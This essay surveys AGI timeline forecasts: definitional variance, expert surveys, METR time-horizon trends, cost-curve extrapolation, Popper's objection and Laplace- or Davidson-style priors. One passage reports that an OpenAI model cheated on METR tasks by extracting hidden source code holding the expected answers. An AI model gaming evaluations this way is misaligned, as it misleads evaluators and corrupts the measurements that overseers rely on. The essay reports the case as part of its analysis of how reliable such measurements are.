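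Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts separately when AI will be able to do most knowledge work and when it will actually be doing much of it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He thinks there is an even chance that AI will actually be doing half of all knowledge work less than ten years after AGI arrives. This implies a date in the mid-2040s or later for AI doing half the work, about a decade after his median date for AGI.

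It is tempting to explain the gap in the AI Impacts surveys in the same way, with HLMI as the capability and the full automation of labour as its deployment. Sarma and colleagues do so when they write that the date of 2116 requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility in both cases. Some may have disregarded the instruction, as Grace and colleagues themselves suspect, but nobody knows how many. (Language models did most of the drafting of the RAND report. Its human authors checked the text, but these two errors about the survey remained.)

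The stages matter because people need forecasts for different purposes. A government worried about AI that can break into computer networks has to be ready by the time such AI first exists. A ministry planning to retrain accountants can wait for signs that employers are using AI for accounting. Neither could plan around a date for AGI without knowing which stage it referred to.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

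A simple calculation shows how unclear definitions add to uncertainty. Suppose someone hears that AGI is coming but doesn't know which of three definitions the speaker means. The forecasts for these definitions have mean dates of 2029, 2033 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of 6 years. (The standard deviation is the typical distance from the mean, and its square is the variance.) The figures are invented, but the dates are near some of those in the table.

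If the listener thinks the three definitions equally likely, the average date is about 2037.3. By what statisticians call the law of total variance, the overall variance is the average variance within the definitions plus the variance of their mean dates:

6² + [(2029 − 2037.3)² + (2033 − 2037.3)² + (2050 − 2037.3)²] / 3 ≈ 36 + 82.9 = 118.9

The listener's standard deviation is 10.9 years, the square root of 118.9. About 70 percent of the variance (82.9 out of 118.9) comes from not knowing the definition. If the speaker says which definition he means, the standard deviation falls to 6 years.

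That share depends heavily on which definitions people use, so no single figure can describe how much of the disagreement about AGI is a matter of definition. If the listener could rule out the definition with the 2050 date, the two remaining means would be four years apart, and the definitions would account for only 10 percent of the variance (4 out of 40). If the choice were between HLMI in 2042 and the full automation of labour in 2098, they would account for 96 percent (784 out of 820).

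The standard deviation of 6 years within each definition may also be too low. The middle half of Alexander's forecast runs from 2027 to 2045. In a bell-shaped distribution, that 18-year range would mean a standard deviation of about 13 years, and the forecast's long tail of late dates probably makes the true figure higher. Using 13 years raises the variance within each definition to 169, and differences between definitions then account for about a third of the total variance. Agreeing on one definition would reduce the listener's standard deviation only from about 16 years to 13.

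The framing of a question can move forecast dates nearly as much as these three definitions do. The 2023 survey asked about HLMI in two ways and got dates of 2040 and 2057, each 8.5 years from their average. Not knowing which version a forecaster had answered would add a variance of about 72, compared with 82.9 for the definitions in the example.

### Disagreement about the same target

Sarma and colleagues conclude that a clear definition of AGI removes only some of the disagreement about when it will arrive. In their view, people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They reviewed other people's research and did not test this claim themselves, but several surveys support it.

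The best evidence that experts disagree about more than the definition of AGI comes from a question that didn't mention AGI and left little room for interpretation. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a published list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81 percent or more, while another quarter put it at 30 percent or less.

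Forecasts also vary with researchers' backgrounds. In Grace and colleagues' survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, although both groups had read the same definition. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that AI could one day improve itself repeatedly, but not on when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

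The public and AI company staff are even further apart. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked American adults and staff at the AI company Anthropic whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. They found that 39 percent of the public and 91 percent of the staff expected it. The staff know more about the newest models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and the survey can't show how much each contributes to the gap. Some of the gap could also still come from the definition, because a Nobel-level discovery is vaguer than a proof of a named theorem.

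In the same survey, more than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. This result is harder to interpret because the two groups were forecasting the automation of different jobs. Most Americans don't write software for a living, so both forecasts could be correct.

With a looser definition, researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews took in the first nine days of October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. By that definition, 22.3 percent thought AGI already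 existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five, so the median date was around 2030. The sample is small, and "a wide range" could mean ten kinds of task or a thousand. But a more exact definition would not settle a further disagreement about how the technology works: 52.4 percent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while others thought current methods were or might be enough.

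A year of new evidence doesn't always settle disagreements about dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares how accurately people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast AI's progress during 2025. Those with the later dates did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Forecasters can agree fairly well about what AI will do next year and still disagree by decades about when it will match people at everything.

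## Whether measured trends can replace a theory

Forecasters can agree about next year because they can extend a recent trend by twelve months. Some think that, even without a theory of intelligence, the same method can predict when AGI will arrive. Researchers have tested this kind of forecasting on many other technologies and know its usual errors.

### Cost curves

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. The costs of many other technologies also fall this way, at very different rates. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with a drift:

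y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + noise

The drift μ is the average yearly change. For solar panels it was about −0.10, a fall of roughly 10 percent a year. The noise is each year's random departure from that average, and its effect is permanent. After a bad year, the forecaster projects from the higher cost and doesn't expect a return to the old line.

They began with 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly been falling. They then put themselves at a date in the past, estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes, and compared their forecast with what happened. They did this for every possible starting year, which gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. In their model, the average squared error grows in proportion to

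τ + τ² / m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past changes used. The τ is there because each year's luck adds to the last. The τ²/m is there because the forecaster has misjudged the drift and repeats the mistake every year. With five past changes, the expression equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is the square root, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one.

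The real errors grew at close to this rate, but they were larger throughout than the simple model predicts because good and bad years tended to come in runs. A longer history helped. With sixteen past changes, the expression for twenty years falls from 100 to 45. Choosing a different rule would have helped less. Wright's law links cost to the total number of units produced, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when Moore's law gives a large error, Wright's law usually gives one of similar size in the same direction.

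To turn a trend into a date, Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival technology that cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and never got cheaper. With solar prices falling at a continuous rate of 10% a year, solar panels would match the rival's price after ln 3 / 0.10, or about 11 years, in 2024. They could calculate this date because they had a stable measure, the price per watt, and a fixed target, the rival's price.

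Farmer and Lafond's results show that a trend can be a better guide than a theory. Physicists understood nuclear fission well when the first commercial plant opened in 1956, but the cost of nuclear electricity then rose by a factor of two or three. Between 1956 and 2013, the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330, though no theory had predicted that rate. Farmer and Lafond left out nuclear power and 12 other technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, so the errors they measured apply only to technologies already known to be improving. They expect that theories will eventually explain why some technologies improve faster than others, and that forecasts will then improve.

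### How METR measures a time horizon

The closest thing AI has to a price per watt is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

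chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and METR chooses h and β to fit the model's record. The model has a 50 percent chance of success when t equals h, so h is called the 50 percent time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6, so the model should succeed at 82 percent of one-hour tasks and 40 percent of 24-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. An AI that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person.

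| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
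| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

The first four rows come from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and remeasured many of the models. In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised high values of β and so made every curve too shallow. Correcting this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, so the true figure for Opus 4.5 could be nearer 256 minutes than 320. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

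According to METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Even the slowest of these rates multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year, while DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies tend to progress more erratically, which is a reason to expect larger forecast errors for AI.

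The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a partial check. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses a rule of thumb that five points on the index equal one doubling of the horizon at 80 percent success. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 130 days, which is close to METR's rate since 2023. But both measures rely on tasks that are easy to mark, so they could share a bias.

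Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest readings on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

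### How far the measure can be trusted

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails. In February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. None of its tasks took longer than 30 hours. Only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of these. In May, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

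Near this limit, the results depend heavily on details of the calculation. When METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved the model's record. The drop occurred because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it took longer to fall to 50 percent. When METR left out publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the set, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

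OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
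| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. That is more than a year of progress if the doubling time is 89 days, and two and a half years if it is 196.5 days.

A forecaster can tolerate some of these errors, because an error by the same factor for every model doesn't change the rate of growth. If METR had overstated every horizon by a factor of two, the doubling time would be the same and every forecast date would be later by one doubling, or three to six and a half months. Errors that differ between old and new models are more serious. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent.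 The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mainly because the tasks had changed. One of the time horizon's inventors, writing for METR (2026), thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

Critics also question what an hour on this scale means. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR largely concedes the first objection. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking, and none involves working with anyone else. The people it times are also new to each task, so an employee who already knows the code might finish much sooner.

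METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for one kind of work is 100 times shorter than the one for programming, it must double 6.6 times to reach programming's current level. That would take about 1.6 years at the fast rate and 3.6 at the slow one, provided that it grows as quickly as the horizon for programming.

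Naam believes the time horizon grows more slowly in real work. He uses data OpenAI and Google have published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. At 80 percent success, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. A projection from Epoch's index and METR's tasks gives a horizon 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would suggest.

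This is the most serious evidence against extrapolating from METR's chart, because it concerns the work that AI companies most want to automate. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take newcomers, and Naam reports that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. The growth may also look slower because staff give AI harder tasks as they come to trust it, which would hold down the success rate even while the models improved. Five months of data from one company isn't enough to distinguish this from a real slowdown.

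METR's November update supports Naam's broader point about messy work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but training one to choose good research questions is much harder when nobody will know for a year whether a choice was good.

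### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the measure is sound and the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview. Reaching a horizon of H hours then takes log₂(H / 16) doublings. For a working month of 167 hours, this is log₂(10.4), or 3.4. The table converts several target horizons into dates.

| Finishing line | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 196.5 days each |
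|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 300 days: January 2027 | 665 days: January 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 620 days: late 2027 | 1,370 days: December 2029 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 760 days: April 2028 | 1,680 days: October 2030 |

The report about GPT-6 Astra allows a rough check. A 40-hour working week is 1.3 doublings above 16 hours, so reaching it should have taken 118 days at the fast rate or 260 at the slow one. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, about 170 days after March, which is between the two predictions. The check is weak because 16 hours was a lower bound and METR had changed its tasks by November.

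The dates in the table cover less than four years, a narrow range compared with the surveys. But METR's data don't show which horizon to use as the threshold, so Evans's objection that nobody knows the distance to AGI still applies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who makes some of the best-known forecasts of this kind, has to choose the horizon that AI would need before it could take over the coding in AI research. In April 2026 he cut it from three years to one year. This change removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about five months at the fast rate and ten at the slow one, even if no model has improved.

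The required success rate is also a choice. An employer would rarely accept work that fails half the time. Naam gives Mythos Preview's horizon at 80 percent success as 4 hours, which is two doublings below 16 hours. Requiring 80 percent therefore makes every date in the table six months to a year later.

There may not be a finite finishing line at all. People find longer projects harder too, but a machine that was at least as good as people at tasks of every length might have no length at which it began to fall behind. Some forecasters therefore expect the doublings to get faster as AI approaches human ability. If the next doubling took 89 days and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, then all the remaining doublings, however many there were, would be over in

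89 / (1 − 0.9) = 890 days

In 2025, METR compared accelerating curves of this kind with steady exponential growth and found that the exponential fitted much better. It has also seen no sign of growth levelling off. But a curve that will eventually flatten looks exponential at first, and METR points out that small differences in the early data then lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Curves that fit scaling-law data equally well also diverge when extrapolated.

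Evidence of acceleration has appeared since then. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. However, Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

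The forecast depends on why the doubling time has been shrinking. If AI is speeding up its own development, the doubling time should keep shrinking, and the dates in the table are too late. If the cause is rising spending, the pace will depend on how long companies can keep increasing it. Both explanations fit the past trend, so a theory of how AI improves would help determine which is right.

### How recent forecasts have fared

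The nine months after METR published its original paper in March 2025 provided a first test of its trend. The horizon grew about sixfold. The paper's main result, a doubling time of seven months, would have given a factor of 2^(9/7), or 2.4. METR had also said that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024, which would have given 4.8. The faster trend was fairly close, but nobody could have been sure in March 2025 that it was the right one to extend.

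The best-known forecast built on such trends is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, an AI company automates its own research during 2027 and soon has machines far more capable than people. When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they estimated that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen and a half months. Some of them had expected slower progress than the scenario describes, so this doesn't refute their views, but anyone who used the scenario as a timetable would have expected progress too soon.

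More recent verdicts depend on the measure. Naam calculates that the original scenario overestimates the length of the real tasks AI can now do by a factor of more than 100. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi looks instead at how much AI speeds up AI research, and concludes from METR's report on Anthropic that progress is several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, since AI might double the speed of research by doing a very large number of short tasks for people who still direct the work.

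Experts who relied on judgement have more often been too cautious, at least about benchmarks. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts estimated an 8.6 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, estimated 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from newer benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Specialists inside the field have also underestimated it. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while METR's estimate for Anthropic is about 2, with a range that starts at 1.3.

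These cases suggest that forecasters predicting how AI will do on a well-defined test a year from now should start from the trend and distrust a feeling that it must soon slow down. But there are too few cases to show how large the errors usually are. Farmer and Lafond could attach probabilities to their forecasts because they had thousands of earlier forecasts from dozens of technologies to check. METR has about seven years of data on one technology, and the models in its series build on one another, so they don't provide independent tests.

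No AGI forecasts have been resolved yet. Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses, because without resolved forecasts nobody can tell whether events given a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. Faster growth since then has weakened that evidence, but it hasn't made the study more informative about work that no program can grade.

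METR's trend supports a forecast that sometime between early 2027 and early 2028, AI will succeed at half of the self-contained programming tasks that take a skilled newcomer a month. METR could check this forecast with enough tasks of that length. A forecast that AI will be able to manage a hospital by then also requires an assumption about how success at programming carries over to managing people, and neither METR's horizons nor Epoch's index measures that.

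## What a missing theory should do to a forecaster's confidence

Measured trends leave gaps that no theory of intelligence can yet fill. Some people who accept this conclude that AGI must be far off, others that forecasts should cover a wider range of dates, and others that nobody should give a probability. A fourth group starts from a formula designed for people who know almost nothing about the subject.

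### Unsolved problems and the distance to AGI

Sceptics of short timelines often list research problems that AI has yet to solve. One such list has six: breaking complicated plans into simpler ones, as someone organising a wedding does; continuing to learn after training ends; learning from video as well as text; learning from a few examples; coping with things unlike the training data; and becoming far more reliable. On this view, LLMs have made no progress on any of the six, and AGI will take as long as solving them all.

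Such a list can imply a long wait even if each problem looks manageable. Suppose researchers have an even chance of solving each problem within ten years, the yearly chance stays constant, and the problems are independent. The chance that they solve all six within t years is

(1 − 2^(−t/10))⁶

This doesn't reach 50 percent until about 32 years have passed, because the slowest problem decides the date.

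But the ten years is a guess, and using three years instead lowers the answer from 32 to just under ten. The problems also may not be independent, because one new method could solve several of them, and nobody can tell from a list of problems how many. Translation, summarising and answering questions, for example, were separate specialisms with their own methods until researchers found that a large network trained to predict text could do all three.

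Progress on the problems in this list has also been uneven. The list illustrates poor generalisation with a DeepMind program that could play 57 Atari games but not a 58th, whereas GPT-6 Astra learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games as it played them. Longer time horizons suggest progress in planning too. Continual learning and efficient learning look much harder to solve, although AGI may not need to learn as efficiently as people do.

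Some of these sceptics add that progress in basic science is unpredictable, so nobody can tell whether AGI is 30 or 120 years away. If they are right, they can't be very sure that it is more than ten years away. Rutherford dismissed atomic power in 1933 because of a problem that looked insoluble, although Chadwick had already found the particle that would solve it. Sceptics can reasonably say that scientists seldom solve six hard problems in quick succession. But that argument is based on how long research usually takes, and the lack of a theory doesn't strengthen it.

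### Wider forecasts in both directions

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that ignorance undermines long forecasts as much as short ones. To know that AGI is decades away, a forecaster would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find, and people seldom know that until they have nearly finished. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely, and in 1942 he produced one. Both men were leaders in their fields, so anyone who knew less had even less chance of predicting these advances.

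Yudkowsky once attended a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and the other named scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, where the best result was then between 50 and 60. Within months a new method had reached about 70, still short of the predicted limit but much closer to it. Yudkowsky concludes that most confident talk about how far off AGI is comes from people who have no model of progress.

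His historical cases all involve experts who expected too long a wait, but experts have also expected breakthroughs too soon. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, and there is still no commercial fusion power station. Together, the two kinds of mistake are a better reason to widen the range of dates in a forecast than to move the forecast earlier.

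Widening a forecast can greatly change the near-term probability. Suppose a forecaster's median for AGI is 20 years from now, with 80 percent confidence that the wait will be between 10 and 40 years. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, AGI has a 0.5 percent chance of arriving within five years and a 2 percent chance of taking more than 60. If the forecaster then widens the range to 4 to 100 years and keeps the median at 20, those chances rise to 13 and 19 percent. So anyone who expects a moderately long wait and then admits to knowing less should take early arrival more seriously. Someone who was nearly certain of AGI within three years should instead give early arrival a lower probability after the same admission.

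It is harder to say how wide the range should be. A chemist in 1800 forecasting the most powerful bomb anyone would build by 1950 would have had gunpowder as the obvious guide. TNT, which came later, releases only modestly more energy for its weight, but fissioning a kilogram of uranium releases as much as some 20 million kilograms of TNT. A range wide enough to include a fission bomb would have been useless for planning, and the chemist could not even have ruled out a bomb that set fire to the atmosphere. Some people think we are equally ignorant about AGI.

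One reply is that clues such as the colours metals give to a flame were available in 1800, although nobody knew how to interpret them. Scientists have since become better at reasoning about things they have never seen. In 1848 the German physician Julius Robert Mayer calculated that a Sun made of coal would burn out in about 5,000 years. He wrongly concluded that falling meteors kept it hot, but he had ruled out ordinary burning. Similarly, a forecaster can learn something about AGI from what AI can already do, without a theory that explains it. The missing theory is a reason to forecast a wider range of dates, but not to treat every date as equally likely.

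### The argument against giving any probability

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that some forecasts are impossible in principle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he was attacking people, Marxists among them, who claimed to have found the laws of history. In outline, his argument runs:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
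3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The second premise is plausible because anyone who could say exactly what a physicist will discover next year would already have discovered it.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what depends on knowledge nobody has yet. He remarks that people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power or the internet, so they did not consider them unlikely. One extension of his view to AI is that continuing a trend without knowing its cause is no better than believing in magic. On that view, if AGI depends on future discoveries, any probability for its date would be prophecy.

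Popper's argument shows that nobody can forecast what a discovery will be, but it doesn't rule out estimating how often discoveries happen. Physicists can't say when a given radium atom will decay, but they know that about 0.04 percent of radium atoms decay each year. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, cites data showing that mathematicians settle about one in 170 notable unsolved conjectures each year. From a list of 100, they should settle about six over ten years, and a forecaster can estimate this without knowing how to settle any of them.

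However, the arrival of AGI is a single event, and a forecaster has to decide which group of past events it resembles. Someone who treats it like a mathematical conjecture can't test that choice by counting how often AGI arrives. The reply to Popper therefore shows that a probability can make sense, but not that any particular estimate is accurate.

Deutsch's example from 1900 also fits AGI poorly, because people have been thinking about human-level machines since at least 1950. Their position is closer to that of Rutherford and Soddy in 1903, who knew that atoms held a great deal of energy but not whether anyone could release it. Popper's argument does not apply if existing methods will produce AGI once companies have enough computing power, since the date would then depend mainly on money and engineering. Researchers disagree about whether existing methods will do so. Popper accepted conditional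 predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will follow if a government fixes prices.

The critics are right to ask forecasters for their reasons. In a 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that within five to twenty years AI would learn as people do. When the interviewer asked how, he said he had opinions but could not discuss them freely. Outsiders can't tell whether his range comes from a promising method or a hunch, so they have little reason to adopt it. This is a good objection to an unexplained forecast, but not to probabilities in general. Even a government that makes no preparations for AGI is acting on a view of how likely it is, whether or not it writes down a number.

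### Laplace's rule after 70 years of failure

A forecaster who wants a number but distrusts every theory can start with a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident someone should be that the Sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. After n sunrises and no failures, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is the share of sunrises in the record after adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure.

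For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and so far every trial has failed. AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, which makes 70 failures by 2026. The chance that the next year also fails is 71/72, the chance for the year after that is 72/73, and so on. For ten more years the fractions multiply to

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/81, or 12.3 percent.

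The rule behind this figure is too optimistic about 1956. It gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance in the first ten. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the chance for that first decade rises to 99 percent, although nothing about AI has changed. The choice of unit hardly matters now, since counting in months gives 12.5 percent for the next ten years. But the optimism about 1956 still inflates the result.

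Davidson keeps Laplace's method of learning from failure but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, and n years have since failed, the chance of success in the next m years is

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

With N = 2, this formula is Laplace's rule. With N = 300, which Davidson prefers, the formula gives 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 percent. The table shows how much the result depends on N. The third column starts the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, which leaves 26 failures.

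| Chance in the first year | Next ten years, counting from 1956 | Next ten years, counting from 2000 | Years from now to reach 50 percent, counting from 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12.3% | 27.0% | 71 |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 11.8% | 119 |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.4% | 169 |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 369 |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1,069 |

Someone who expected AGI to be hard to build learns little from 70 years of failure. If they gave it a 1/300 chance in the first year, their yearly estimate would have fallen only to 1/370. Davidson points out that failure so far is weak evidence that AGI is still distant. To give AGI a very low probability in the next decade or two, a forecaster must have expected in 1956 that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

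To choose the first-year chance, Davidson looked for groups of past events that AGI might resemble. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers eventually achieved, in a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list omits, he suggests 1/300 as a cautious figure and 1/50 as an optimistic one. He gets about 1/170 from the mathematical conjectures and less than 1/130 from technologies that transformed work and society, because these are so rare. To test what happens when other technologies are treated the same way, he supposes that scientists are trying to build ten transformative ones. He expects fewer than one success every twenty years, so the yearly chance for each should be well below 1/100. By comparison, Laplace's rule would predict more than one success per decade if each had already failed for 70 years.

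Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. He also tried counting research effort instead of years. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have both grown quickly, so a decade now contains many more trials by these measures. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted years, with 64 failures at the time. It rose to 8 percent when he counted researchers' work and to 15 percent when he counted computing power. He then combined the three, with a 10 percent initial weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

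A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post that explains the method, objects that a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning and calls the result useless. But a forecaster can think about the length of the whole project instead of trials, because a first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within 299 years. Davidson also tested models in which AGI needs several steps in sequence. After a few decades, they agreed with his simpler model to within a factor of two, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for there being only one. Calling the result useless is partly fair, because the result depends mostly on N and the evidence for N is thin.

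### What counts as success

The formula counts failures, so it needs a definition of success. Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Some of the researchers in the Cybernews poll think AGI already exists. By their definition, success has already happened, so the formula no longer applies.

Even people who agree that 70 years have passed without success can be forecasting different things. No system has passed Metaculus's easier test, and machines cannot yet do every occupation. Laplace's rule gives each event the same 12.3 percent chance in the next ten years, although forecasters expect them about seventy years apart. A forecaster could choose a smaller first-year chance for the harder target, but Davidson concedes that judgements as rough as his may not reflect small changes in the definition.

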